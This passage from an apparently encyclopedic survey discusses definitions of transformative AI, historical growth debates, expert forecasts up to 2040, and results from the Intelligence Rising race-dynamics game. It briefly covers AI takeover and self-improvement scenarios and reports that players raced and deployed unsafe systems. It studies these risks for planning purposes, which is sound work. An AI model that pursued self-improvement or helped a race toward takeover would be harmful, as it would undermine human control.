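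In a reply to Garfinkel, Paul Christiano accepted that much of the data was unreliable but drew a different conclusion. He thought a model with three separate phases fitted the period since 1500 terribly, even though it has more adjustable parameters than a smooth model and so ought to fit better. He also suspected that people take the phases seriously mainly because they grew up hearing about two revolutions. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) reports a "very crude" analysis in which the industrial revolution falls almost exactly on the long-run trend. Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

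When Roodman fitted his model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a 10% chance of output as high as that of 1820, and he conceded that growth may come in episodes. But he pointed out that Hanson's phases don't imply a more stable future. Hanson extrapolated from past jumps to suggest that the next phase could have a doubling time of days or weeks. That is a lot to infer from two jumps, and Roodman also thought it quite possible that the episodes were over.

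Garfinkel's caution seems right for the period before 1500, where the question can't be settled from the numbers. For the three levels, this means the contrast between ancient and modern growth is secure, but the idea that production revolutions form a distinct class is still mostly an interpretation.

### What drove the revolutions

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone admit that scholars haven't agreed on any single technology that caused either revolution. Later in the paper they write that one technology initially drove each of them, domesticated plants for the agricultural revolution and steam power for the industrial revolution. The two statements are compatible, since a technology can start a process that needs much else to continue, but they weaken the analogy with AI. If steam power needed cheap coal, new institutions and many other inventions to transform society, then asking whether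 AI could do "what steam did" leaves out most of what happened.

Ben Garfinkel's later work, *The impact of artificial intelligence* (2023), gives a more specific reason to expect a revolution. He argues that AI is beginning to emerge as a general purpose technology, and that such technologies usually transform economies, armies and politics very gradually. AI could also become what he calls a revolutionary technology if it eventually replaces human labour in most domains. He considers the Neolithic (agricultural) and industrial revolutions the closest parallels to the period that would follow.

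Garfinkel's condition explains why growth might become fundamentally different. Companies can build machines much faster than families can raise workers, so an economy that no longer needed human labour could reinvest its output in more machines and grow much faster. Even after electrification, the supply of workers still limited growth. The argument is weaker if some essential tasks still need people, because those tasks would then hold back the rest of the economy. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), which surveys recent growth models, distinguishes futures with explosive growth from those where such bottlenecks limit it. Garfinkel's version also makes the definition depend on abilities again, but it gives forecasters something to look for besides a resemblance to the industrial revolution.

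### Whether the lower levels come first

In 2019 Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argued that radical change had always followed the invention of a merely transformative technology in the past, so radically transformative AI would probably follow middle-level AI. They named four ways it could arrive. In a "radical shift", a single breakthrough, perhaps from a secret research programme, would bring radically transformative AI without any lesser changes beforehand to serve as a warning. They called this very unlikely and expected a "rapid", "accelerated" or "incremental" shift, but did not define those terms. How quickly AI might go from human-level ability to superintelligence is a separate question, because the four shifts concern how much AI has already changed society by then.

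The final version of the paper leaves the order open, which fits the evidence better. "Always" referred to only two cases, and those show that a technology came first, not that society went through a period of middle-level change. Steam engines pumped water out of British mines for much of the 18th century while most of life went on as before, and according to an IMF (2025) article, steam was at first too small a part of the economy to drive fast growth. It is hard to find a time when steam had changed society about as much as electricity later did, but no more. The final definitions go by potential, so under them the steam engine would arguably have been radically transformative from the start.

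Nuclear weapons have not led to a broader transformation in eight decades, which shows that a lower level of transformation need not lead to a higher one. But they are not evidence that the radical level could arrive without warning, and planners most need to know whether it could.

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) sketches three possible paths, each with a different transformation coming first. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until it suddenly begins to improve itself quickly, much as in a radical shift. In a "turbocharged economy", AI agents speed up many industries and put large numbers of people out of work before any such explosion. On the third path, AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate.

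Forethought, a research organisation, thinks planners pay too much attention to the silent path. Current AI already seems close to systems that could bring large changes, and technology rarely advances in big jumps. These are reasonable grounds for expecting some warning, but only if people adopt AI quickly enough for its effects to show before the next breakthrough. Forethought also suggests that funders and governments could change the order by speeding up the technologies they want early, such as tools for better collective decisions.

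The economic and information paths might both pass through the middle level, but a government would need to prepare for them differently. For the economic path, it would need legal rules for AI agents and a plan for mass redundancies. For the information path, in which AI changes how people form their beliefs, it would need a way to find out which AI tools people could trust.

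## Use in forecasting and strategy exercises

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also named technologies that might reach each level. They offered their main candidates as examples rather than predictions, but these are specific enough to compare with what has happened since.

### The technologies they had in mind

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought the AI of 2021 might be enough to reach the narrow level if governments and armies used it more widely. Besides surveillance, they mentioned swarms of autonomous armed drones, which might change war as irreversibly as nuclear weapons did.

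Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found it plausible that middle-level AI would arrive "over the next decade", so by about 2031, and suggested two techniques that might bring it about. One was offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from records of past decisions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program tries out actions and learns from the rewards, which works for a video game but not for a hospital, where the trials would be on patients. The main difficulty with the offline version is that the program may favour a treatment that doctors rarely gave, and the records then contain too little evidence to show whether it works. A 2020 method called conservative Q-learning reduces this problem by lowering the program's estimates of how well unfamiliar actions will work. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought such progress might let AI make decisions from start to finish,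 whereas most AI at the time only supplied predictions to help people decide.

The other technique was scaling up language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text. Researchers had found that these models kept improving as they grew and were trained on more data, with no sign of leveling off. The largest could also learn a new task from a few examples. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone expected larger models to let people operate machines in ordinary language, and guessed that AI researchers would find this technique the more plausible of the two.

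They were more tentative about the radical level. They imagined systems that combined a language interface with powerful decision-making and could collectively replace most current jobs, whether as one human-level machine or as many separate services. Like Karnofsky, they thought AI might also transform society by speeding up science.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

Language models have advanced much further than reinforcement learning from old records. Reinforcement learning has mattered mainly as a way to train language models on tasks with checkable answers. The best models now look rather like the combination Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone had in mind for the radical level. They take instructions in plain language, work as agents, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

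The most striking results are in mathematics. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. By the end of that month, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI, according to *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026). It is hard to imagine any group persuading the whole profession to stop using AI, so mathematics may be a better example of narrowly transformative AI than surveillance or drones, although nobody proposed it as one.

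Mathematics is also a small-scale example of a measure of progress losing its value. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solved problems were only ever a proxy for understanding.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's key indicator of the middle level is a pervasive rise in productivity, and the evidence for that is much weaker. More than a billion people use AI, but that doesn't show how much of their work it affects. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that generative AI assisted about 4% of American work hours in November 2024. The panel's median expert expected 18% by 2030. If AI makes people 25% more productive while they use it, total output would be about 1% higher with AI assisting 4% of hours and 4.5%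 higher with 18%. The 4% estimate is two years old and the share is probably well above that now, but even at 18% the gain would fall far short of what electricity eventually produced.

Reports from AI companies, which should be among the first to benefit, are mixed. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) reports that each engineer at Anthropic contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. But more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. In the same month, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Decrypt, October 2026). The lab's chief has since called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

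Weak productivity figures are not strong evidence that AI has yet to reach the middle level, because Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone expected a delay. General purpose technologies tend to raise productivity only after years of improvement and many complementary inventions. The delay also makes productivity a poor warning sign, since the gains may appear long after the change has become irreversible.

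AI has not replaced most jobs. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, December 2026). In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That could still happen, but there is little sign of it so far.

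The definitions are based on potential, so AI can belong at the middle level before its effects appear in economic statistics. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) already associate that level with what generative AI was beginning to show in 2024, and the case for placing AI there is stronger now. It is less certain that AI belongs at the radical level. Mathematics is an unusually favourable field for AI because a computer can check a proof and no experiments are needed, whereas a new drug still needs years of trials.

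### What the expert panel expects by 2040

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers for forecasts about AI every month. It also asks "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, and members of the public. In the eighth round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, it asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. The institute published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

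The question used the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician and writer Nate Silver devised for the book *On the Edge*. Like the earthquake scale, it is logarithmic, so an invention at one level is ten times as powerful as an invention at the level below, and inventions become rarer as the levels rise. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, quotes Silver's description of each level. Level 7 is for technologies of the decade, such as credit cards. The next three are the ones that matter most here:

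| Level | Silver's examples | Experts | Superforecasters | Nearest of the three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Electricity, cars, the internet | 35% | 34% | Middle |
| 9 | Agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons | 24% | 23% | Radical for agriculture, narrow for nuclear weapons |
| 10 | AI taking over humanity's dominant position | 11% | 8.5% | Radical |

The last column is an interpretation, since neither Silver nor the Forecasting Research Institute matched the scale to Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's levels. The match is loose. For example, Silver puts nuclear weapons beside agriculture because they were the first invention with the potential to destroy humanity, though he admits they are an odd case. The scale also has no test of irreversibility. Silver describes level 9 inventions as having "unalterably" changed history, but a technology could reach level 8 through broad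 disruption that people later undid.

With those reservations, experts gave AI about a 70% chance of having at least as much impact as electricity by 2040, and half of that probability was for an even larger impact. These figures add a date and a probability, which the paper's definitions don't include.

Forecasts had risen modestly since the panel first answered the question in the summer of 2025. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. On a logarithmic scale, those rises correspond to impacts about 1.6 and 2.5 times as large. The share of experts who thought level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. But 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than a level and 11% moved down by more than a level.

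Because the scale is logarithmic, small probabilities of high levels matter more than they appear to. If each level has ten times the impact of the one below, the experts' 11% for level 10 accounts for about four-fifths of the impact they expect on average. A planner who prepared only for the most likely level would ignore most of the expected change. However, there is no unit for measuring impact, so the calculation shows little beyond what the scale implies.

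The same survey asked about AGI, defined as AI that beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming that happened, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would be by 2039, or roughly 20% overall. Yet experts on average gave a 35% chance of level 9 or above by 2040. Medians and averages aren't exactly comparable, but the gap suggests that many experts think AI could have an enormous impact without matching people at everything, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argued.

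The panel has underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would advance. In 2025 its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, each with a million-dollar prize. A 60% forecast isn't wrong just because the event happened, but experts who expected it within 18 months would have given a figure near 100%, and a quarter of the panel gave less than 30%.

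The panel also forecast the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success, measured by the time a human expert would need. The best result was 1.5 hours when the eighth round opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the round closed, a new Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours.

If AI's abilities determine its impact, the panel's forecasts for 2040 are probably too low as well. But its impact may depend more on how quickly people can put those abilities to use.

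### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make that argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI will spread at a pace set by people and institutions, and that people can stay in control of it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of new AI methods from the development of products, and both from the slow process in which people and organisations change how they work. Progress in the laboratory can be very fast while the last stage takes decades. Factory owners, for example, needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity. In areas such as medicine, safety rules and the cost of mistakes slow adoption further. They also distrust benchmarks, which tend to test the parts of a job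 that are easiest to measure, so passing a bar exam doesn't show that a model can do a lawyer's work.

In Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's terms, this is a case for the middle level and against a fast arrival at the radical one. Narayanan and Kapoor do expect very large changes eventually, and compare the future of work to the industrial revolution, when machines took over physical labour and people moved into running the machines. The dispute is largely about speed, which is part of what makes a change extreme. Their view is also compatible with much of the panel's forecast, since level 8 is the level of electricity. (Narayanan is one of the co-authors of the panel's first working paper.)

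The events of 2026 fit this argument. AI's abilities grew faster than experts predicted, yet unemployment stayed low and productivity gains remained hard to find. One would expect roughly this pattern if adoption were the bottleneck, but also just before a sudden change, so the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

How quickly AI spreads probably depends mainly on whether it can adapt to companies as they are. A factory owner in 1900 had to redesign the building around the electric motor. If a company could hire an AI agent much as it hires a remote worker, and the agent could learn the existing routines, much of that delay would disappear. Regulators and customers could still slow adoption, but the 40 years that electrification took would be a poor guide to the timing.

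### Intelligence Rising

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wanted researchers to explore such possibilities with methods like scenario planning. Gruetzemacher had already worked with Shahar Avin, James Fox and others to develop *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game for this purpose. Avin began the project at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) after a three-person role-play in 2017 that "did not end well". The definition of radically transformative AI on CSER's page for the game comes almost word for word from the paper.

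The game usually has four teams. Two play governments, normally the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. A session takes about four hours and often covers ten to fourteen years, with each turn representing two years.

In every turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and decides how to spend its research capacity. It can keep either secret. Teams commit before they know the others' choices, and a facilitator then works out the results, often with dice. Teams also have a budget and scores for soft, hard and cyber power, which affect whether their actions succeed.

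Research moves the teams along a "technology tree", a chart of which advances depend on which others. Its two lanes, one for language and models of the world and one for reinforcement learning, closely resemble the two paths in the paper. The tree has four tiers, while the paper has three levels. At the fourth tier, research can lead to AGI, which in the game means an agent that pursues goals, or to Drexler's comprehensive AI services, which are made up of many separate systems. Both count as radically transformative, and a team that deploys either must roll dice to find out whether it is safe.

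### What happened in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. The companies in the games nearly always ended up racing each other when their research was public. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it in their own work. Several teams frequently reached radically transformative AI in the same final turn. Teams that fell behind stole research through cyberattacks, and in quite a few games they attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its system.

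Players rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and when they did, somebody usually broke the agreement. The best outcomes came when players began building trust early and agreed on ways to check compliance, though even then the ending typically depended on dice rolls.

In the 2024 preprint of the study, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues add that no team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game and many players knew a good deal about AI safety. This is worrying, but it may partly reflect the setting. People who have spent four hours trying to win a game have little reason to stop on the last turn, and they risk nothing by going ahead.

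American elections, held every two turns in the game, also caused trouble because a change of party often broke the trust behind earlier agreements. Gruetzemacher told Axios in 2025, for *Seeing the future of AI*, that races in the game are very sensitive to changes of power in the United States.

The study is useful as a collection of experienced observers' impressions, but it is weak evidence about how a real race would go. The findings come from three facilitators, who also helped design the game and write the paper. Each listed observations separately, and they then grouped the results in a session led by a fourth author. But they had been exchanging lessons for years, so their views weren't independent. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the games and relied mostly on memory for the rest. Players came largely through word of mouth from circles already interested in AI risk.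 Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems.

Some of the findings also follow from the rules. The study reports that governments reacted too slowly and that companies outpaced them. But the designers built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The companies' speed is therefore an assumption, though the players' failure to act early is still informative. The race itself is also an assumption, since the game gives each team its own conditions for winning.

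### A level of impact as a finishing line

*Intelligence Rising* takes a term for an effect on society and applies it to a technology that a team can build. A team reaches the radical level when it completes the required research, before the system has had any effect on people's lives.

A game needs a milestone like this so that players know what they are racing towards and the facilitator can tell when they have reached it. A change in the measures of human progress would be impractical as the endpoint of a four-hour session. Players can also steal the technology, hide it or agree not to build it, which they couldn't do with a social transformation. Because comprehensive AI services count as well as AGI, the game preserves some of the paper's point that the change need not come from a single humanlike machine.

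But the game leaves out the period that Narayanan and Kapoor consider decisive, when people either reorganise their lives around what laboratories have built or don't. It assumes that AGI would transform society radically, which planners might want to test. AI that transformed society through slow, wide adoption without reaching the fourth tier would not count as radical in the game.

It also gives players little reason to think about irreversibility, which is central to the paper's definitions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that most players seemed unaware that their early choices would limit what anyone could do later. A version that continued for a few turns after deployment would make players face the consequences of those choices and show whether the other teams could still undo any of the change.
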